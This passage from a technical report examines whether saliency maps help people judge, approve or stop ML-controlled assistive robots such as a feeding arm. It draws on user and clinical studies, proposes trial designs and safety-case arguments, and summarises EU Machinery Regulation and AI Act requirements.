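For every goal, the most popular answer among people who saw the saliency map was wrong. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those answers were correct. This test is hard for a saliency map because the map explains the next action, not a long-term goal. But a safety assessor could easily make the same mistake by judging a whole task from a map of one moment.

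### Experiments with physical robots

No published study appears to have tested whether saliency maps help anyone approve, reject or stop a physical robot. The closest experiments measured people's opinions or tested simpler displays.

Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, built a wheeled robot that displayed Grad-CAM heatmaps and spoke a sentence about what it saw. Of 30 students and faculty members, 73.3% agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 66.7% agreed that the explanations increased their trust. The researchers did not check whether participants understood the decisions correctly. A language model wrote the sentences from a caption and a summary of the heatmap, and was instructed to end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase". The instructions did not include the robot's planned route, so participants may have felt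 they understood a decision from a sentence that had little to do with it.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. The 25 participants steered an assistive arm with a joystick while the arm guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Some displays showed or named only the arm's best guess, while others gave several candidates with confidence scores.

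Every display significantly increased the share of time in which the arm's guess was right, compared with the same arm without feedback. Showing the other candidates as well did not significantly increase it further. Reported trust rose significantly only with a box around the best guess, and only in one of the two tasks. In the other task, every display helped but none significantly raised trust, so the benefit would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire. The participants came from a university campus, and the researchers leave tests with people who have motor impairments to future work.

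### Heatmaps in medical imaging

The closest high-stakes evidence comes from clinicians who read medical images with AI assistance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34.

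Only six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's advice in 86% of the cases that the researchers had included because that advice was wrong. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

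The count of 23 positive studies also overstates what explanations add, because it includes gains from the AI's answer itself. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real clinical work and did not change their diagnoses. In a third study, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer.

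Explanations can raise average accuracy and still make some users less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. But 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did equally well.

Wrong advice is the most important case for safety. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), radiologists who consulted a correct suggestion about a mammogram had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis, while those who consulted an incorrect one had a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis. They often looked at the heatmap before the suggestion, but the size of their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The heatmaps did not solve this problem, but they may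 not have caused it either, since *Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

A study that uses only correct AI advice can make explanations look safer than they are. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image, and non-specialists benefited most. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment could not measure how often physicians would follow wrong advice.

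*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that clinicians can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expert readers disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often the experts were right.

These results may not carry over to robots. A radiologist judges one patient and can look for the tumour in the scan, but a robot's safety assessor judges a policy that will act in thousands of situations. The assessor can't tell from an image whether the policy would work with a new collar, and so may depend on the map more than a radiologist does.

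### What each audience needs

**Engineers** can follow up a map with a test, so they benefit from seeing the full map, maps from other methods and the effect of hiding each region. None of the agent experiments above tested professional robotics engineers. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes a suitable task, identifying what would have to change in a scene for the agent to act differently. An engineer could predict which collar would move the spoon, then test the prediction.

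Safety assessors often see only what the manufacturer sends them, and a manufacturer could pick the most reassuring frames. Frames should therefore be selected by a fixed rule, such as taking the last ten before contact in every run. Each map should come with the method's rate of missed cues and the results of tests that physically change the highlighted object.

**Clinicians and therapists** decide whether a device suits a particular patient. They know anatomy, so a map of muscle signals might help them spot a misplaced electrode, as one helped Gozzi's colleagues find an error in their electrode diagram. But this knowledge could also make an unfaithful map more convincing to them. Researchers could test whether the map helps by secretly swapping two electrodes and measuring how quickly therapists find the fault with and without it. Clinicians and therapists also need the patient's own results,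 such as how often the prosthetic hand opens by mistake when the arm is raised.

**Carers** need to know when to step in. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts success rates and descriptions of failures from real robot evaluations, and the participants valued both. A carer would probably find a warning such as "the spoon has hit the cheek when the user turned towards the window" more useful than a heatmap. The study mainly measured opinions, so a trial would still have to test whether such a warning makes carers step in at the right moment.

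**Users** need to know what the device is about to do and how to stop it. A box around the target, like the one Belsare and colleagues tested, is a better starting point than a saliency map. Users also need a way to correct the device. *An Interaction Design for AI-enhanced Assistive Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pascher, 2024) cites research in which people felt less in control when a robot worked autonomously and less stressed after switching to manual mode.

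No saliency study appears to have focused on users with aphasia, low vision or cognitive impairment, so the following are suggestions to test:

- People with aphasia have difficulty using or understanding language, often after a stroke. A photograph of the next item of food may work better than a sentence, and they should be able to answer a trial's questions by pointing.
- People with low vision may not be able to see a coloured overlay. A vibration or a short spoken cue could replace it. Some of Belsare and colleagues' participants found long spoken explanations distracting, but their general preference for a screen says little about people who can't see one well.
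- People with cognitive impairment may need one cue at a time, with the same meaning every day. The device must remain safe if they forget or misread it.

### Designing a trial

A trial should measure whether people make the right decision and how long they take. Asking them whether they trust the maps or find them useful is a poor substitute. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses with and without AI advice. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

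Each map condition also needs its own group of people. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they always read each scan without the heatmap first. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* has a better design, in which one group received the AI's prediction and another received the same prediction with saliency maps.

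Finally, faults should be about as rare in the test as in practice, because people who see a fault in every second case are likely to stay more alert than people who see one in every tenth. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* tested physicians on sets of X-rays with a higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the full study group.

In a hypothetical trial for the feeding arm, 180 trained assessors each judge 40 policies, of which 4 are faulty. For each policy, they decide whether to release it or hold it back for more tests. All of them see the same success rates and videos of the arm with familiar clothing. The trial assigns them at random to three groups of 60:

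| Group | Maps |
|---|---|
| No map | None |
| Real map | The map that the method produces for each policy |
| Misleading map | Real maps for sound policies, but each faulty policy comes with a sound policy's map |

The faulty policies come from a pool of 24, so that the result doesn't depend on just four of them, and each appears equally often in every group. The engineers confirm each fault beforehand by changing the scene and measuring the spoon's path. Sixteen of the policies rely on clothing or bedding. The other eight send the spoon to a remembered position, a fault that a map may not reveal. These eight are included to test whether a reassuring map makes assessors overlook other faults.

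Before the trial, the manufacturer sets the results that would justify using the maps. Compared with no map, real maps must reduce the share of faulty policies that assessors release by more than 5 percentage points. Any increase in the share of sound policies that assessors hold back must be less than 10 percentage points, and the maps must add no more than a minute per policy. The whole 95% confidence interval for each result must meet the limit, not just the average.

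The first two limits follow from the costs in the earlier example, where releasing a faulty policy cost 100 units and holding back any policy cost 5. Among 1,000 policies, 100 are faulty. Catching 5 more of them saves 95 units each, or 475 in total, while holding back 90 more sound ones costs 450. A result at both limits would therefore still be slightly better than having no maps.

Each group makes 240 judgements of faulty policies. If the correlation between one assessor's judgements is 0.2, these are worth about 150 independent ones. Suppose assessors release 40% of the faulty policies without a map and 20% with a real one. The standard error of the difference is

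$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{150}} \approx 0.052$$

The trial then has about an 83% chance of showing a reduction of more than 5 points. Trained assessors are hard to recruit, but halving their number and doubling their workload would lower that chance to about 66%.

The group with misleading maps shows how much harm the maps could do if the method stopped working, for example after a camera change. Suppose real maps reduce the release rate of faulty policies by 20 percentage points and misleading maps increase it by 20. If assessors respond to each kind of map the same way when they see a mix, the net reduction falls below 5 points once more than 37.5% of the faulty policies have misleading maps.

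Users need a different trial, because it would be unsafe to have a faulty policy feed them. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) offers a partial template. Its participants watched ten videos of a moving robot, each about ten seconds long, and predicted what it would do next. A feeding-arm user could watch the arm feed a mannequin and press a stop button whenever the spoon seemed to be going off course. Most of the runs would be safe, as they would be at home. The engineers would record missed hazards, needless stops and reaction times.

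## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

The feeding arm's manufacturer now has maps, recorded runs, alarm rates and the results of a trial with assessors, but none of these alone shows whether the arm is safe enough to sell. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence, so an assessor who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

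*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It provides standard patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence during development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that automatically brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, and reports that the process has six stages and results in 34 pieces of safety evidence. The component's safety case also has to fit into the case for the whole machine, so the argument about the feeding policy is only one part of the argument about the arm.

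*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. AMLAS therefore suits policies trained by behaviour cloning better than those trained by reinforcement learning. It is also a poor fit for a prosthesis decoder that keeps adapting while someone wears it, because the evidence would describe an earlier version of the network.

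The safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. "A new collar shifts the spoon tip by less than 6 mm" is a robustness requirement, but "the policy attends to the mouth" is neither a performance requirement nor a robustness requirement.

### Where a map can enter the argument

A map is more useful as evidence against a claim about what the policy relies on than as evidence for it. For example, a manufacturer may claim that "the policy does not need the collar to find the mouth". A map that leaves the collar dark supports this claim only weakly, even when the method has passed its faithfulness tests, because a dark region may still affect the action. If a tested method highlights the collar, the manufacturer has a reason to doubt the claim, even if every run so far has succeeded.

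Engineers can also use maps to direct tests to likely weak points, and problems found earlier are easier to fix. Work related to AMLAS divides a component's life into data management, model learning, verification and deployment. If a map of an early version highlights the collar, the engineers can record demonstrations with other collars straight away. If they find the problem during verification, they have to retrain the policy and restart the count of successful runs.

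After an accident, a map can suggest which part of the scene to investigate. Suppose the spoon hits a user's cheek, and a map of the last few queries is bright on a new cushion. The investigator can replay the recorded images with the cushion edited out, then repeat the approach on a mannequin with and without a real cushion. If the cushion moves the spoon by more than 6 mm, the manufacturer has found a likely cause and a gap in its safety case, which must then cover cushions.

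The health service in England requires health IT systems to have a safety case and a hazard log, which is a running list of hazards and the measures against them. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a routine part of both. It argues that attention maps and methods that score inputs, such as SHAP and LIME, can make a model's reasoning auditable.

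A hazard log is a sensible place for saliency and attention maps, but an auditor cannot tell from a map alone whether it highlights the right regions. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's chest X-ray study, for example, MedGemma's attention maps highlighted the wrong ones. Each map therefore also needs a record of how often the method misses a known cue and what happened when someone changed the highlighted object.

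### One argument for the feeding arm

The table sketches one branch of the arm's safety case, with invented results.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the head in the same position, changing the clothing, bedding or wall to items on the agreed list shifts the spoon tip by 6 mm or more in fewer than 1% of approaches |
| Evidence from behaviour | 300 approaches to a mannequin, each with a different combination drawn at random from the list, and no shift of 6 mm or more |
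| Evidence from maps | Maps of 50 recorded approaches, from a method that revealed the planted cue in 20 of 20 test policies; no item on the list was bright |
| Assumptions | The list covers what users own; the mannequin is a fair substitute for a face; the camera is where it was during the tests; the arm runs the version of the policy that the engineers tested |
| Counter-evidence | In 9 of the 50 maps the headrest was bright, and the list contains no headrests |

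The counter-evidence undermines the assumption that the list is complete, but it does not contradict the claim, which covers only items on the list. The 300 runs could not have exposed this problem because they all used the same headrest. The engineers should now add headrests to the list and test several. If the spoon stays on course, they can record the result and keep the claim; otherwise, they have to retrain the policy and repeat the runs.

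An assessor should ask to see the last row first, because manufacturers have little incentive to fill it in, and a safety case with no counter-evidence usually means that nobody looked for any.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines four categories of evidence for safety cases and bases the argument on a model of what causes harm. In such a model of the feeding arm, the collar affects the policy's estimate of the mouth's position, the estimate affects the spoon's path, and the path determines whether the spoon hits an eye. The map covers only the start of this chain. The 300 runs measure the path, which reflects all the earlier steps. A limit on force acts at the end, so it protects the user even if the manufacturer has misunderstood everything before it.

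### Whether maps add anything to the tests

A serious objection to the argument above is that the safety case would be just as strong without the map. Nobody should trust a map until a behavioural test confirms it, but once the engineers have changed the collar and measured the spoon, they already know what they wanted to know. If the map and the test disagree, they should rely on the test. On this view, the time spent on maps would be better spent on more test runs.

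The objection is largely correct for approving a release, because the claim is about the spoon's path and only the test runs measure that path. A manufacturer that can test every relevant combination doesn't need maps.

Manufacturers can rarely test everything, and a map can help them choose what to test. Suppose there are 100 combinations of collar and lighting, the policy is unsafe with 5 of them, and the engineers have time to test 10 thoroughly. If they choose at random, they find 0.5 of the unsafe combinations on average and have a 58% chance of finding none. If maps put 3 of the unsafe combinations among the first 10, the engineers find all 3 in 50 hours, at five hours per combination. Random selection would need about 60 combinations, or 300 hours, to find 3 on average.

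Whether real maps are this good is an empirical question, and the measure that would answer it is simple:

$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{distinct faults found}}{\text{tests run}}$$

Maps are worth using to choose tests if they help find more faults per test than both random selection and experts working without maps. Beating random selection is not enough, because an experienced engineer would probably think of testing collars without a map. The comparison should count distinct causes rather than failures, since ten white collars that all divert the spoon in the same way reveal one fault. It also needs policies whose faults the researchers already know, either because they planted them or because they tried every combination in simulation.

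Direct replay is a harder method for a saliency map to beat. If the engineers already have a photograph of each collar, they can feed the photographs to the policy and measure how far the planned path moves, without using a map. Majumdar and colleagues' predictions from edited images worked similarly and were accurate enough to decide what to test first. But a map can point to something nobody thought to photograph, such as the headrest, so a fair trial should include faults the engineers didn't list.

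*IMPACT-VLA* provides the closest evidence for using maps to choose tests. Ranking inputs by their effect on the next action was much better than chance at identifying the ones that decided the outcome. But each input was a whole sensor during a whole phase, and the study did not compare the ranking with an expert's judgement. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that maps are a good way to choose tests.

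A manufacturer that uses saliency maps to choose tests for finding faults also needs randomly chosen tests to estimate how often the arm still fails after repairs. Runs chosen because a map looked suspicious do not represent ordinary use, so their failure rate can't support a claim such as "the arm fails in fewer than 1% of approaches". These runs also concentrate on the bright regions of the map, so they would miss a fault in a dark region, however many were run.

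### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then, and products placed on the market under it before that date may stay on sale.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone two cybersecurity provisions, including the one on software logs, because the industry did not expect the relevant standards until late 2026. The European Union's consolidated text of 29 May 2026 still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date, and the July amendment concerns the rules on AI.

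Annex I, Part A, of the regulation lists categories of product that must go through specific assessment procedures. They include safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

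This wording may apply more readily to a runtime monitor than to the policy it monitors, because a filter such as KNOWS is meant to protect the user, while the feeding policy is meant to deliver food. A manufacturer that adds an attention-based filter to make its robot safer may therefore need a new assessment. It is less clear whether a network with fixed weights counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation's definitions do not include the term. A manufacturer should settle this with its assessor before designing the monitor.

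Several of the regulation's requirements affect what a manufacturer has to explain, record or document:

- Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".
- If software ensures a safety function on such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for one year.
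- A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover the five years after each upload.
- If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it.

The first of these comes closest to a duty to explain, but a heatmap would be a poor way to meet it because it doesn't show the operator what the arm will do next. A box around the next piece of food would work better.

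The recording duties exist so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. They don't specifically mention camera images or a diffusion policy's random starting numbers, both of which an accident investigator would need. The manufacturer should keep these records voluntarily, with the user's consent, since the images may show someone eating at home.

Saliency results fit naturally in the documentation, as part of the account of testing and limitations. But saliency maps are neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting any of the four requirements.

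The regulation also requires manufacturers to first eliminate hazards or reduce them through design, then add protection against the risks that remain, and only then inform users about what is left. Showing a saliency or attention map to the user or carer belongs to the last step, so it can't compensate for a missing limit on force.

### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The strictest ones, for high-risk systems, were due to start in August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates as of December 2026 are:

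| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

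The last row reflects a change made by the Omnibus, which removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The final wording of those requirements is not available in December 2026, but they must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. Until standards for them exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act.

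The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the introduction to the law, functions intended solely for user assistance or convenience are not safety functions. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this exclusion for a feeding policy, even though the policy assists its user, because a failure could injure an eye, which fits the second part of the definition.

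Medical devices follow a different route. They stayed in the group to which the AI Act applies directly, according to Team-NB, an association of the independent bodies that assess medical devices. Manufacturers go through one combined assessment for the AI Act and the device rules. A manufacturer that sells a feeding arm or prosthesis as a medical device should therefore plan for both sets of rules from August 2028.

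That plan may change again. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its negotiating position on the reform, as reported in Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full assessment. These changes are not yet law.

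Rules outside the EU and technical standards need to be checked separately, using their current texts. For devices sold in the United States, the relevant documents include the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled devices and on planned changes to their models. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and joint ISO and IEC work covers AI in functional safety, which concerns control systems that must work correctly to prevent harm.

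### Revalidation after a change

Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. A scheduled retraining would fall outside this definition, even if the new policy relied on entirely different parts of the scene and the earlier saliency evidence no longer applied.

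If an independent body has approved a type of machine, the manufacturer must report every modification that may affect whether it still meets the requirements, and must get additional approval for that modification. Approval certificates last at most five years, even if the machine doesn't change. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

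It is safer to treat each saliency map and each run as evidence about only one version of the policy, with one arrangement of sensors and one group of users. Retraining invalidates the old maps because the new network may rely on the headrest instead of the collar. Repeating only the old tests is therefore risky, because they concentrate on the old policy's weaknesses and could miss new ones. The engineers should compute new maps, look for regions that have become brighter, and test those regions along with the earlier faults and a fresh random selection.

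Smaller changes need checking too. Agarwal's faster version of π0.5 had the same weights but completed fewer tasks. A replacement camera with a wider lens makes the mouth smaller in the image, which alters both the policy's input and the areas used to calculate each object's share of the saliency. As a quick first check, the engineers can feed the same recorded scenes through the old and new set-ups and compare the planned paths. If the paths differ a lot, they should stop and investigate. Otherwise, they can move on to physical runs, which are still necessary.

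Safety evidence can stop being valid when a new group of users starts using a device, even if the device hasn't changed. If engineers tested a feeding arm only with people who can hold their heads still, they have no evidence of how it performs for people with tremor. Similarly, when a manufacturer adapts machines to individual users, the Machinery Regulation requires the samples submitted for approval to represent the range of users. This is a good minimum for a prosthesis or an exoskeleton even where the rule does not apply.

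### Minimum evidence for each use

The table proposes a minimum for each of the five uses. The legal requirements come on top of it.

| Use | Minimum evidence | What voids it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging during training | The map changes when the engineer randomises the network's weights; changing the highlighted object alters the action more than a control change of similar size | Retraining; a different task or camera | A second engineer, who repeats the failed run |
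| Approving a release | Complete runs on the physical device within its limits, some with changes that maps suggested and some with random ones; the method's rate of missed planted cues; separate results for each user if the device reads body signals | Retraining or a faster version of the same network; a new or moved camera or electrode; a new user group; objects outside the tested list | An assessor who did not develop the policy, and an independent body where the law requires one |
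| Stopping or correcting a robot at run time | Missed and false alarms per run, at a threshold fixed in advance; the slowest response time; a safe stop at every stage of the task; protection that works without the monitor | Retraining the policy, even if the monitor stays the same; a slower computer; a new camera, task or user group | A safety engineer who did not build the monitor, and an independent body where the law requires one |
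| Investigating an accident | The logged inputs, software version and random starting numbers; maps from two different methods; a reconstruction in which changing the suspected object changes the movement | Missing or overwritten logs; analysis of a different policy version; a camera that someone moved before the investigator measured its position | An investigator independent of the manufacturer, with access to the device |
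| Informing an operator or user | A trial in which the intended users stop or correct the device more reliably with the display than without it, including runs in which the display is wrong | A new display; retraining that changes how the device fails; users with different vision, language or cognitive needs | A specialist in user testing, together with users, carers and clinicians |
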